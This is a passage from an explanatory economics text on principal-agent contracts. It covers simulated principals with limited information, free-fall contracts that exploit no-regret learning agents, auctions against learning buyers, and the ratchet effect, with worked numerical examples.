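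In the companion study, too, limited memory on either side harmed only the agent. The principal therefore had no reason to improve her memory, and the agent could not benefit from improving his.

The agent can lose 60 per cent of his utility in the benchmark and still prefer the job to refusing, because his outside option is worth zero and all of that utility is rent. He earns this rent because the principal can only choose a share and cannot charge him a fee, so a share large enough to make him work hard leaves him a rent, as a floor under pay does.

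### Why her mistakes cost her little

The running example with a floor under pay works in the same way. A success is worth 100, effort costs the agent 100e², and the principal's best bonus is 50. If she misses it by a fraction δ and offers 50(1 + δ), the two sides get

principal: 12.5 × (1 − δ²)

agent: 6.25 × (1 + δ)²

| Bonus | Principal's profit | Compared with a bonus of 50 | Agent's rent | Compared with a bonus of 50 |
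|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5 | 84% | 2.25 | 36% |
| 40 | 12 | 96% | 4 | 64% |
| 45 | 12.4 | 99% | 5.1 | 81% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 100% | 6.25 | 100% |
| 60 | 12 | 96% | 9 | 144% |
| 70 | 10.5 | 84% | 12.25 | 196% |

At a bonus of 50, a small increase brings the principal as much extra output as it costs her. Her profit is therefore flat at that point, and she loses almost nothing by setting the bonus slightly higher or lower. But the agent's rent keeps rising with the bonus, so the same small change makes a large difference to him.

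George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made the general argument in 1985, in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* Someone who comes close to their own best choice loses an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error. That best choice was not also the best one for other people, so their gain or loss is roughly proportional to the error itself. Akerlof and Yellen applied this to firms that leave wages and prices unchanged when the money supply changes. Each firm gives up very little profit, but if many firms do this, output and employment can change a good deal.

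The argument holds only when the principal's profit is nearly flat around her best choice, which isn't true of every contract term. If she can sell the job for 25, asking for 24 loses her 1, but if she asks for 26 the agent refuses and she gets nothing. A better outside option for the agent can also remove the flatness. If the agent in the table could get 5 elsewhere, he would turn down a bonus of 40, which is worth only 4 to him, and she would lose her whole profit. In the simulation he has no such alternative, so she can underpay him by a wide margin without him refusing.

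This explains why a badly informed principal can do almost as well as a perfect one, but not why the agent loses. If she offered 40 half the time and 60 the other half, he would get an average of 6.5, slightly more than if she always got it right. For him to lose 20 to 60 per cent, her errors must mostly be offers that are too low.

### Why her mistakes are on the low side

The cause may be the way she searches. Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*, set out a closely related model in enough detail to check. If the agent's effort is a, luck is θ and his share is φ, then

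output: x = 50a + θ

agent's utility: 2(1 − e^(−φx/2)) − 0.1a²

(The text describes the agent's productivity as a number between 0 and 1, but the value that Leitner and Wall list for the simulations is 50.)

However much money he gets, it is never worth more than 2 units of utility to him, so he loses interest in extra pay fairly quickly. At average luck, where θ is zero, he chooses the effort at which

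50φ · e^(−25φa) = 0.2a.

The left side is the utility he gains from a little more effort, and the right side is the utility he loses by exerting it. A larger share raises the reward for effort, but it also makes him richer, so he cares less about the reward. His effort therefore peaks at 1.918, when his share is 2.1 per cent, and falls to 1.63 at a share of 5 per cent.

The principal's best share is 2.0 per cent, which gets her an effort of 1.917. She keeps the other 98 per cent of the output. If she aims for less effort than that, and pays no more than it takes to get it, the two sides end up as follows:

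| Effort, compared with the best | Agent's share | His average pay | Principal's profit, compared with the best | Agent's utility, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00% | 1.92 | 100% | 100% |
| 98% | 1.57% | 1.48 | 98% | 80% |
| 95% | 1.34% | 1.22 | 96% | 67% |
| 90% | 1.12% | 0.96 | 91% | 54% |
| 80% | 0.85% | 0.65 | 81% | 37% |

The second row is the striking one. Near its peak, effort barely responds to the share, so a principal who settles for 2 per cent less effort can cut the agent's pay by more than a fifth. She loses 2 per cent of her profit and he loses 20 per cent of his utility. (These percentages depend little on how burdensome effort is. If it were five times as costly to him, he would keep 82 per cent in that row instead of 80.)

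The best effort, 1.917, is also almost equal to the highest effort that any share can induce from the agent, 1.918. The principal considers only efforts that she thinks he would choose, so practically all of them are below the best one. Leitner and Wall mention that, as a result, the agent's effort in the first round cannot exceed the best effort.

There is a second reason why he ends up underpaid. An effort of 95 per cent of the best can come from two different shares. One is the 1.34 per cent in the table. The other is about 3.35 per cent, at which he works less because he is already well paid. The higher share would leave her with 94 per cent of her best profit, not much less than the 96 per cent she gets from the lower one, but it would give him 142 per cent of his benchmark utility. She always takes the lower share. (The printed formula for choosing the share only has her maximise her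 own utility. On its own, this would make her pay nothing, but the text makes clear that the share must also lead the agent to choose the effort she wants.)

The principal's errors cost her little profit because profit is nearly flat around its maximum, but they hurt the agent because her search approaches the profit-maximizing pay from below. This is an inference from the equations, not an argument that Reinwald and colleagues make, and it strictly applies only to the functions that Leitner and Wall use, when luck is average.

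A rough calculation suggests that the effect is about the right size. If luck never varies, suppose she draws efforts at random between zero and the upper limit. She starts with one and draws two more after each of the first 19 rounds, keeping the best so far. By the last round she has seen 39 efforts, the best of which averages 97.5 per cent of the limit. The agent would then be about a fifth below his benchmark even without noise, which is close to the smallest losses in the simulation.

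The calculation matches the largest losses less well. For the agent to lose 60 per cent, his effort would have to be about 18 per cent too low. In this calculation that would cost the principal about 17 per cent of her profit, which is too much to call "near-optimal". Something else probably adds to the agent's losses when luck varies a lot.

In the running example, a principal who searched at random would not have this bias. She would be about as likely to aim too high as too low, because effort keeps rising with the bonus and her best choice of effort, 0.25, is half of what she could get by offering the whole 100.

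### Was it a risk premium?

Reinwald and colleagues instead attribute the agent's loss to the principal withholding his risk premium. She can do this because she controls the premium parameter, and it secures her own utility at his expense. They allow that she may do it unintentionally.

The agent does bear risk without compensation. When he decides whether to accept the offer, he calculates his utility from a single forecast of output, as though that output were certain. He therefore never asks for a risk premium, though the risk still lowers his actual utility.

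The premium is too small to account for most of what he loses, however. In the linear model earlier, it came to r/2 times the variance of his pay, where r measures his dislike of risk. Leitner and Wall set r at 0.5. With the best share of 2 per cent, the figures for the three noise levels in *ProjectSarah* would be:

| Standard deviation of luck, compared with output | Standard deviation of his pay | Risk premium | Utility he loses if she doesn't pay it |
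|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.48 | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| 45% | 0.86 | 0.19 | 8.6% |

Withholding the premium would reduce the agent's utility by less than a tenth even at the highest noise level, and by almost nothing at the lowest. The principal would also gain little, since a premium of 0.19 is about 0.2 per cent of her profit.

It is also doubtful whether the benchmark contained a risk premium that she could withhold. *ProjectSarah* defines the amount of noise as a percentage of the benchmark output. The simplest way to do this is to calculate the benchmark first, at average luck, and then add the noise. If Reinwald and colleagues did this, the agent's benchmark pay includes nothing for risk.

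The agent would also accept the job without a premium, because he is well above his outside option. His loss is mostly rent, and at every share in the earlier table he would still be better off with the job after allowing for the risk.

The principal takes most of every gain and loss from luck. If output falls by 43, an agent with a 2 per cent share loses 0.86 and the principal loses about 42. But she is risk-neutral, so variation matters to her only if it changes her average payoff. The companion study describes the risk from the environment as "solely carried by the agent". This cannot be right about money, but it fits better if it means that only the agent is harmed by the variation itself.

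### Repeated setbacks

In a closer study of the search, Leitner and Wall had the principal sometimes look only at efforts similar to her last one and sometimes only at more distant ones. How lucky she thinks she has been affects which she is more likely to do. Leitner and Wall varied this tendency, how far "similar" extends, and both sides' memory (1 round, 3 rounds or unlimited). They also added a fourth noise level of 65 per cent, for a total of 108 scenarios, and again ran each one 700 times for 20 rounds.

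They found what they call the Sisyphus effect, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder up a hill. The principal raises her effort target step by step until it is close to the best level. But she doesn't know the upper limit, and her idea of what is possible shifts with each new forecast of luck. If the limit drops below her target, the target no longer looks feasible. She can't tell how far she has overshot, so she starts again from a random point in the range.

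The limit on what any share could get out of the agent falls when the principal expects good luck. The agent would then earn more without working harder, so he would care less about earning still more. With the functions above, a forecast of good luck worth 45 per cent of output lowers that limit by about a fifth.

Restarting is far worse for the agent than for the principal. If the new effort happens to be half the best one, then according to the equations she gets about 51 per cent of her best profit and he gets only about 12 per cent of his benchmark utility. A principal who remembers only one round restarts often, because she bases her forecast on a single draw of luck, which may be unusual. With a longer memory she averages many draws, so the limit moves less.

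The closer the principal gets to the best effort, the smaller the shift that will undo her progress. This is why Leitner and Wall found that she sometimes did better with a search that kept her further away. In the calmest setting, with a memory of one round and an equal chance of looking near or far, the agent's effort in the last round averaged 74 per cent of the best effort when "near" covered a tenth of the range and 83 per cent when it covered a third.

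Memory made a larger difference:

| Memory on both sides | Average effort in the last round, compared with the best |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 65–84% |
| 3 rounds | 77–92% |
| Unlimited | 88–97% |

These results are worse for the principal than those of Reinwald and colleagues. Output is proportional to effort at average luck and she keeps nearly all of it, so she loses about a third of her profit when effort is 65 per cent. A principal with a one-round memory was well short of the benchmark even in the calmest setting. The two models differ in how she searches, which may be why she seems so much more robust in one than in the other. A badly informed principal does almost as well as a perfect one when her search takes her close to the optimum and lets her stay there.

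Two earlier models from the same group also suggest that information about luck is the main difficulty. *Decision-facilitating information in hidden-action setups* (Leitner and Wall, 2019) found that good information about the environment was crucial in almost all situations. Knowing about more of the possible efforts helped only when both sides were already well informed about the environment. In *An Agent-Based Model of Delegation Relationships With Hidden-Action* (2020), a forerunner of the memory studies, the pay scheme came close to the best one when the environment was stable.

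### When the agent works too hard

The agent can misjudge luck too. If he expects bad luck, he expects to be poorer, so extra money is worth more to him and he works harder. With the best share of 2 per cent, he works at 1.92 when he expects average luck. He works at about 2.36 if he expects luck to take away 45 per cent of the benchmark output, and at about 1.52 if he expects it to add as much.

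Leitner and Wall call it excess effort when the agent works harder than the benchmark. This happened in 1 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. When it happened, his effort exceeded the benchmark by an average of less than 1 per cent in some of the calmest scenarios and as much as 32 per cent in the noisiest.

A longer memory made the agent overwork by less each time, but in calm and moderately noisy settings it often made him overwork more frequently. In one scenario with 25 per cent noise, he overworked 4 per cent of the time with a memory of one round, by an average of 9 per cent. With unlimited memory, he overworked 11 per cent of the time, by an average of 3 per cent. This happened because the principal's memory changed along with his. When she remembers more, she restarts less often, so she spends more time asking for nearly the best effort, and a small error is then enough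 to take him past it. Leitner and Wall conclude that she can use incentives to influence how often he overworks, but not by how much.

The same numbers may explain why the agent's own memory hardly mattered in the study by Reinwald and colleagues. His utility is also nearly flat around his best choice of effort. If luck is average, working at 2.36 or 1.52 instead of 1.92 lowers his utility by only about 4 per cent. The principal is affected much more, gaining about 23 per cent at 2.36 and losing about 21 per cent at 1.52. But he errs in both directions, so over many rounds his errors nearly cancel out for her. Nearly all of her errors leave him with less, so they do not cancel out for him.

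### Does it count as opportunism?

The abstract of *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* describes the principal's behaviour as apparently driven by opportunism. Economists usually use the word in Oliver Williamson's sense of self-interest seeking with guile. The simulated principal is self-interested, since in each round she takes the option she expects to benefit her most and gives no weight to its effect on the agent. But she doesn't mislead him or plan to underpay him. She would have offered the higher share that the benchmark prescribes if she had found it.

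The principal also gains nothing from the agent's loss. In the running example, paying a bonus of 40 instead of 50 makes the agent 2.25 worse off and the principal 0.5 worse off. The missing 2.75 is output they never produced, net of the effort it would have taken. Ordinary rent extraction, by contrast, moves money from the agent to the principal. A principal who deliberately exploits the way an agent learns profits from it and has a reason to continue, while one who sets the wrong bonus by mistake would want to correct it.

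The principal would not pay much to correct her mistake, though, and that seems to describe the problem better than opportunism does. If it cost 1 to find out that the best bonus is 50, she would leave the bonus at 40, because she would gain only 0.5 from the change. The agent would gain 2.25, so together they would be 1.75 better off after paying for the research. He would pay for it if he had the money, but an agent with money could also have been charged a fee, and would have had less rent to lose. In the simulation, he sees the luck that she has to guess at. On average he would probably gain if she knew it too, but the rules give him no way to tell her.

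## What happens to an agent who learns from past pay?

The simulated principal underpaid her agent because her search went wrong, and she gained nothing by it. A principal who knows how her agent learns can profit by deliberately underpaying him. She pays him well for hard work for a while, then stops paying. If he judges each level of effort by what it has earned him so far, the earlier pay keeps him working hard for some time, and she keeps everything he produces.

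*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) works out the best way for the principal to do this. She can change the agent's pay in each of many rounds, but it can never fall below zero. The agent learns only from results and doesn't try to guess her plans, as a new employee might while finding out how much effort a job rewards.

### Regret

After n rounds, an agent can add up what he earned and compare it with what he would have earned by taking the same action every time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines his regret per round as

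(1/n) × [ maxₐ Σᵢ uₐ(i) − Σᵢ u(i) ],

where uₐ(i) is what action a would have paid in round i and u(i) is what he actually got. He is a no-regret learner if this number shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, whatever payoffs he meets.

An agent who always takes the action with the best total so far can have high regret. An opponent who can predict his choice could make that action pay nothing and every other action pay 1. The agent would then earn nothing, although at least one action would have paid in at least half the rounds, so he needs some randomness. A standard method, exponential weights, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its total payoff. With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, it keeps the expected regret below 2h√(ln k/n), which is about 0.02h for three actions and 10,000 rounds.

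Exponential weights nearly always picks an action whose total past pay is at or near the highest. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call such methods mean-based. Over T rounds, a mean-based method gives a probability of at most γ to any action whose total is more than γT below the highest, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Most of the common no-regret methods are mean-based.

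Swap regret is a stricter test. For each of his actions, the agent looks at the rounds in which he chose it and asks how much better some other action would have done in those rounds. He then adds up the possible gains. If the total, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero, he is a no-swap-regret learner.

There is some evidence that people behave like learners of this general kind. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2015 study of advertisers on the search engine Bing, most of whose bids were consistent with no-regret learning. But this doesn't show that the advertisers were mean-based, because, as Hartline points out, a perfectly rational player has no regret either.

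### Sixty rounds with pay and sixty without

In the main example of Guruganesh and colleagues, a success is worth 1 to the principal and a failure is worth 0. The agent chooses among three levels of effort. No effort costs nothing and always fails, moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and high effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds.

If the principal offers the same contract in every round, the agent learns to respond to it as a rational agent would. Paying him 1/3 per success just covers the cost of moderate effort, which succeeds half the time, so she keeps 2/3 in half the rounds, an average of 1/3 a round. To get high effort, which always succeeds, she has to pay 2/3 per success, because high effort costs him an extra 1/3 and raises his chance of success by only 1/2. She again keeps 1/3 a round, and no fixed contract earns her more.

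Now suppose that they work together for 120 rounds. (The results strictly concern very long relationships, but 120 makes the sums easy.) She pays just over 2/3 for a success in the first 60 rounds and nothing afterwards. The table shows what each effort would have earned the agent in total:

| After round | No effort | Moderate effort | High effort | His next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 5 | High |
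| 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 | High |
| 61 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Moderate |
| 90 | 0 | 5 | −5 | Moderate |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | −20 | (the end) |

During the paid rounds, high effort is slightly ahead because the principal pays slightly more than 2/3. When the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 a round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the agent drops to moderate effort almost at once. He stays there because it takes 60 unpaid rounds to use up the 10 that moderate effort had accumulated.

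The principal keeps 1/3 a round for the first 60 rounds, for a total of 20. Over the next 60 she gets half a success a round while paying the agent nothing, which adds 30. Her total of 50 averages 5/12 a round, a quarter more than the best fixed contract would give her. The agent earns 10 in the first half and spends 10 on unpaid effort in the second, so he ends with zero.

The agent has no regret by the ordinary standard, because no single effort, used throughout, would have earned him more than zero. He does have swap regret, because he would have saved 10 by not working in the 60 rounds in which he made a moderate effort.

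In the one-round model, the participation constraint protects the agent from losses. A mean-based agent gets that protection only on average over the whole relationship, even though he could refuse to work in any round without losing anything. The principal can therefore push him below his outside option until his earlier gains run out.

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because the agent's effort falls level by level after the pay stops. A mean-based agent acts as if the principal were offering him the average of all her contracts so far. After 60 rounds at 2/3 and 60 at zero, the average is 1/3, the least that keeps him at a moderate effort.

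That is also why she stops paying halfway through:

| Rounds with pay | Principal's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 45 | 10 |
| 120 | 40 | 20 |

If the principal stops paying after 30 rounds, the agent stops working after round 60 and the remaining 60 rounds are wasted. If she waits until round 90 to stop paying, she pays for successes when she could have had half as many for free.

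Whether he loses anything depends on the comparison. A fixed payment of 2/3 would have given him 20, and a fixed payment of 1/3 would have given him nothing. The principal is indifferent between the two, so a tiny change in the numbers settles it. If high effort costs slightly more than 1/2, her best fixed contract is the one that pays 1/3, and the free-fall contract then raises her profit by a quarter without costing him anything. (Guruganesh and colleagues give this variant too. They put the paid stage at two-thirds of the rounds, but the profit they report requires half.)

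### Free fall in the running example

In the running example with a floor under pay, the best fixed bonus is 50, which gives the principal 12.5 and the agent 6.25. Against a mean-based agent, the principal's best free-fall contract pays a bonus of 100 for the first 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the rounds and nothing after that.

The principal makes no profit while she pays a bonus of 100, because that is the full value of a success. All her profit comes after she stops paying. The agent's effort then declines slowly with the average bonus, from 0.5 to 0.18 in the last round. Over the whole relationship, the principal averages 18.4 a round and the agent averages 3.4.

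So the principal gets 74 per cent of the first-best surplus instead of half, and the agent loses nearly half of his rent. Their combined payoff rises from 18.75 to 21.8 because he works harder on average than he would for a fixed bonus of 50.

### When free fall is the best she can do

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, against a mean-based agent, some free-fall contract is at least as good for the principal as any other sequence of linear contracts (those that pay a fixed share of output). She must know the number of rounds in advance, and the result is exact only in the limit of many rounds. If the only outcomes are success and failure, every contract is effectively linear, so she loses nothing by using only linear contracts.

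The proof starts with an arbitrary sequence of contracts and improves it step by step. While the agent sticks to one level of effort, only his average pay matters, so the principal can replace varying pay with its average. When his record leaves him indifferent between two efforts, she prefers the higher one and can get it with a tiny extra payment. She therefore never gains by gradually raising his effort, and does at least as well by starting with high effort and letting it fall. If she pays him anything while it falls, she would do better to move that money to an earlier round, where it keeps him at the higher effort for longer.

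The best contract then starts at a payment that makes the agent just willing to choose some level of effort, and ends when his average pay has dropped to another such payment. The principal can easily find it by trying each pair of these payments.

With more than two outcomes, free fall is still optimal if the principal fixes one schedule of payments and only scales it up and down. If she may reshape the schedule as she goes, she can sometimes do better. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find an example with four actions and four outcomes. In it, no free-fall contract gets her more than 0.753 a round, while another sequence of contracts gets her at least 0.764, a gain of less than 2 per cent.

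### When both sides gain

A free-fall contract can leave the agent better off than the best fixed contract does. This happens when a principal limited to a fixed contract would settle for low effort.

The earlier example with three levels of effort shows how large the gain can be. Expected output was 1, 100 or 10,000, and the principal made a profit of 1 whichever level she paid for. If the lowest effort is slightly more profitable than the others, she pays the agent nothing.

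Against a mean-based agent, the principal can pay the commission for the highest effort, 99.99 per cent of output, in the first 99 per cent of the rounds and then pay nothing. The agent produces 10,000 a round while she pays him. In the last 1 per cent of the rounds he produces 100 a round at his own expense, and she earns as much from these rounds as from all the others. She averages 1.98 a round and he averages 0.99, so together they get almost all of the 2.98 available.

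Guruganesh and colleagues use a similar construction with n actions. The best free-fall contract multiplies total surplus by a factor that grows in proportion to n, and the agent's payoff by one that grows like the logarithm of n. These cases still hold when the numbers change slightly, but the proof doesn't show how often real jobs resemble them.

A no-swap-regret agent would have received the fixed contract and a payoff of zero. Guruganesh and colleagues conclude that an agent can sometimes do better by committing to the cruder learning method. But he would have to know which kind of job he was in, because in the first example the cruder method could cost him everything he earned.

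### If she does not know when the work will end

The principal has to time the pay cut. In the 120-round example, she is no better off than with a fixed contract if the work ends after round 60. She has 35 instead of 30 if it ends after round 90, and 50 instead of 40 if it ends after round 120. If the work continues past that point, the agent stops working, and a fixed contract would have caught up by round 150. She can start paying again, but she has to raise his average pay before he responds.

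Suppose the principal knows only that the relationship will last between T and γT rounds. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that for any percentage advantage over the best fixed contract, if γ is large enough, she can't guarantee that advantage at every possible end date, even if she picks her contracts at random. Their argument treats the agent's average past pay as a finite stock that she has to run down to stay ahead.

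With the example's numbers, their formula gives an upper limit of e^(1/(2ε)) on γ, the ratio of the longest possible relationship to the shortest, if the principal is to guarantee an advantage of ε. The limit is about 7.4 for an advantage of 25 per cent and about 150 for 10 per cent, though the guarantee may become impossible at lower ratios. If she can beat the fixed contract when she knows the end date, she can also guarantee some advantage over any finite range of end dates, though it may be tiny.

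An open-ended job therefore gives the agent some protection that a fixed-term one doesn't.

### Learners who cannot be exploited

An agent with no swap regret would not have kept working in the second half of the example. When the pay stops, he moves from high effort towards moderate effort because of his record. But he judges moderate effort by the rounds in which he makes it, and in those rounds it costs 1/6 and earns nothing, so he soon stops working altogether. The principal gets about 20 from the 120 rounds, half of what a fixed contract would have given her.

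Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, in general, a player who plans ahead against a no-swap-regret learner gets no more per round in the long run than they could by announcing one strategy and keeping to it. A principal facing such an agent therefore earns no more per round in the long run than with the best fixed contract.

Hartline's short version of the proof averages the contracts that the principal offered in all the rounds where the agent made a particular effort. If he has almost no swap regret, that effort was nearly his best response to the average contract. She could therefore have made nearly the same profit in those rounds by offering the average contract throughout, so she earned at most slightly more than the best fixed contract would have earned her. The same is true for every other effort he made.

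Deng and colleagues show that the ordinary no-regret standard is enough when the agent has only two actions. An agent who can only work or not work is safe from free-fall contracts because they require a middle level of effort for him to fall to. With more actions, the stricter standard is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any way of learning that doesn't keep swap regret low, there is some game in which an opponent can exploit it.

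*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows how good the protection is over a limited number of rounds, for a broad class of problems that includes contracts. Let U* be what the principal gets from an agent who responds perfectly. If the agent's regret is δ per round, she can secure at least U* minus something of the order of √δ with one fixed strategy. If his swap regret is δ per round, she can't get more than U* plus something of the order of δ. With δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, she might lose 0.1 or gain 0.01 relative to U*.

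The asymmetry arises because an agent can be slightly wrong in different ways. An average loss of δ could mean that he makes a mistake with probability √δ and loses √δ when he does. The principal may lose far more than he does from that mistake, for instance if it ruins the project. But such rare mistakes do not let her gain more than small, steady ones do.

The constants can matter a lot. Hartline gives a game in which the planner's gain can be 1/ε times the learner's swap regret, for arbitrarily small ε. With ε = 0.001, the learner has to get his swap regret far below 0.001 for the guarantee to be useful.

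### Why auctions are worse for the learner

The idea of exploiting mean-based learners comes from auctions, where the seller can take even more. Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item a round. In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 the rest of the time. Its average value is 1/2, so the total surplus over 120 rounds is 60, of which the best fixed price earns the seller 30.

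Suppose that she gives the item away for the first 60 rounds and charges 1 for the last 60. The buyer knows each round's value before he bids, and keeps a separate record for each value:

- When the item is worth 1, he always takes it, since he never pays more than it is worth to him.
- When it is worth 1/2, he gained 1/2 each time it was free and now loses 1/2 each time he pays. He keeps buying to the end, at twice what the item is worth to him.
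- When it is worth 1/4, he gained 1/4 each time and now loses 3/4, so his credit runs out after round 80.

She sells in all of rounds 61 to 80 and in about half of the last 40, for a total of 40. She can get as close as she likes to the full 60 by offering a larger choice of bids and timing the free and expensive periods for each. She doesn't have to know how likely each value is. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

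The principal in a contract usually can't extract as much as the seller can. The seller recovers the buyer's earlier gains in money, and the buyer still gets an item he values. A principal who can't charge the agent has to recover his gains through unpaid work, and his effort falls while she does it. In the example with 120 rounds, she left the agent with nothing, but she got only 50 of a possible 60.

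The seller can exploit the buyer because the buyer bids more than the item is worth to him. If he never overbids, the most the seller can take depends on how the buyer's values vary. In the example, Braverman and colleagues describe a scheme that gets 35. The buyer may not see that he should stop overbidding, because he doesn't know the seller's plan. For all he can tell, high prices might be rare and free items common.

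Braverman and colleagues also give a learning rule that protects the buyer. He compares his bids with each fixed bid and also with what he would have done if the item had been worth less to him. When the item is worth 1/2, he notices that he stopped bidding after round 80 in the rounds when it was worth 1/4, and that he would benefit from doing the same. Against this rule, the seller can earn no more in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

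The ordinary no-swap-regret standard doesn't give the buyer this protection. Lin and Chen point out that the upper limit on the principal's gain holds only if the agent has no private information, but the buyer alone knows what the item is worth.

### How fast should he learn?

An agent who learns quickly still uses his whole record, but puts more weight on small differences in it. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies how this affects what an opponent can take from him in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner can use any method from a large family that includes exponential weights, with a constant learning rate η. The opponent knows the game and the method.

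If the learner learns slowly, the opponent can play her safest strategy in every round and profit while he finds out which of his actions are bad. Her gain above the value of the game is on the order of 1/η for each bad action, where η is his learning rate. If he learns quickly, she can alternate between strategies so that he keeps responding to the previous one. In randomly drawn games, this almost always gains her on the order of ηT over T rounds.

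Over 10,000 rounds, leaving aside constants that depend on the game, the two gains are:

| Learning rate η | From his slowness, 1/η | From his haste, ηT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |

The learner does best near η = 1/√T, which is 0.01 in the table. The opponent then gains about 100, or 0.01 per round. The gain per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

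In the contract example, by contrast, the principal's extra profit was 1/12 a round however long the relationship lasted. A zero-sum opponent can only gain what the learner loses, so the learner's low regret limits the opponent's gains. But a principal also profits from the agent's output, and the agent can work unpaid for half of the rounds without any regret in the ordinary sense. A well-chosen learning rate is therefore a good defence in a zero-sum game, but not against a free-fall contract.

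The simulated agent whose memory did not help him was in a different position, since his principal wasn't trying to exploit what he remembered.

### What the principal has to know

The principal has to know what each level of effort costs the agent to time a free-fall contract. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies what she can achieve in a general repeated game if she has to infer his payoffs from his behaviour.

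A principal will find it hard to experiment on a mean-based agent because he responds to the average of past pay. If she has paid 2/3 for 60 rounds and wants to see what he would do for 1/3, she needs another 60 rounds to bring the average down that far, even if she pays nothing. According to earlier work that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite, she may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of his actions just to earn close to what one fixed strategy would earn her if she knew his payoffs.

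The principal therefore aims only for a strategy that no small change would improve much. She can search for one by shifting the average a little at a time and watching when the agent's behaviour changes. Under some assumptions that rule out awkward games, the number of rounds this takes grows only moderately with the size of the game, but exponentially with the precision she wants. The strategy she finds may also be far from the best overall. An agent is therefore much harder to exploit if he keeps his costs private.

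A principal can also search for a contract by trying many of them on simulated learners. Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this in a game where five harvesters collect rewards and the principal can recruit up to five cleaners, who increase the harvest. She chooses how many cleaners to recruit and what share of the harvesters' rewards to pass on to them. The harvesters and cleaners all learn by trial and error under each contract she tries.

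The best contract recruited five cleaners and set the tax at 4 per cent. Each cleaner ended up with 0.28, above the contract's required minimum of zero. The harvesters got 49.96 each, compared with 30.27 without cleaners.

The recruited cleaners end up just above their outside option, and nearly all of what they add goes to the harvesters. This isn't rent extraction by the principal, because she was maximising the return of the whole system. She also didn't exploit the way the cleaners learn, because each contract stayed the same while they learned it. Their low pay looks more like the ordinary effect of a participation constraint.

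### An agent who looks ahead

All these learners look only at the past, whereas a far-sighted agent considers how his results today will change the terms he gets tomorrow. In the free-fall example, he would stop working as soon as the pay stopped. If he also has private information, he can exploit the principal's freedom to change the terms.

The best-known case is a factory under central planning. If the factory has a good year, the planner raises next year's target, so a manager who expects this keeps output down. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, 1985) analyses it for a planner who uses linear incentive schemes and revises them as she learns. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole, 1988) allows for contracts of any shape.

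In the earlier example of information rent, only the agent knows whether his cost per unit is 4 or 8. The principal's best menu for a single year offers 64 for 8 units or 96 for 16 units, which leaves a low-cost agent a rent of 32.

Suppose the principal and agent deal with each other for two years and she can't commit to next year's terms. A low-cost agent who takes the 16-unit deal reveals that his cost is low and earns no rent next year. He therefore takes the 8-unit deal, which gives him the same 32 this year. She will then take him for a high-cost agent and offer him 96 for 12 units next year, which is worth another 48 to him.

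She could try to pay him to be honest by adding 48 to the 16-unit deal, for a total of 144. But 16 units cost a high-cost agent only 128, so he would take the deal, keep the extra 16 and refuse to work for her in the second year. Laffont and Tirole call this the take-the-money-and-run strategy, and it limits what she can pay for information.

She can get round it in this example by moving the two deals further apart. These are her results over both years:

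| | Deals in the first year | Low-cost agent's rent | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She commits to the same menu for both years | 8 for 64, or 16 for 96 | 64 | 160 |
| She can't commit, and pays him to reveal his cost | 6 for 48, or 18 for 144 | 72 | 154 |
| She can't commit, and learns nothing in the first year | 12 for 96 | 80 | 152 |

In the second row, the principal asks a low-cost agent for more than the efficient 16 units, so that a high-cost agent wouldn't gain by taking the low-cost agent's deal and then leaving. Laffont and Tirole show that if costs can lie anywhere in a range, instead of taking one of two values, she can't get every type of agent to reveal his cost in the first year, whatever menu she offers.

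The principal's freedom to change the terms therefore costs her 6 and leaves the low-cost agent 8 better off. Against the mean-based agent, the same freedom raised her profit by a quarter. A principal who isn't sure which kind of agent she has would not know whether to give up that freedom.

Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval tested the ratchet effect in the laboratory in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011). When a worker and a firm could deal only with each other, workers who could produce a lot often held back, as the theory predicts. The effect nearly disappeared when firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. With competition, a firm that cuts a worker's pay after he shows what he can do may lose him to another firm, and a worker who holds back may lose his place to someone else.

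## What if the agent misjudges the job or his alternatives?

An agent accepts or refuses a contract based on what he expects to get from it. In the standard model, as Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo describe it, his expectations are right on average. If he is wrong about the odds, he can accept a contract that leaves him worse off than if he had refused.

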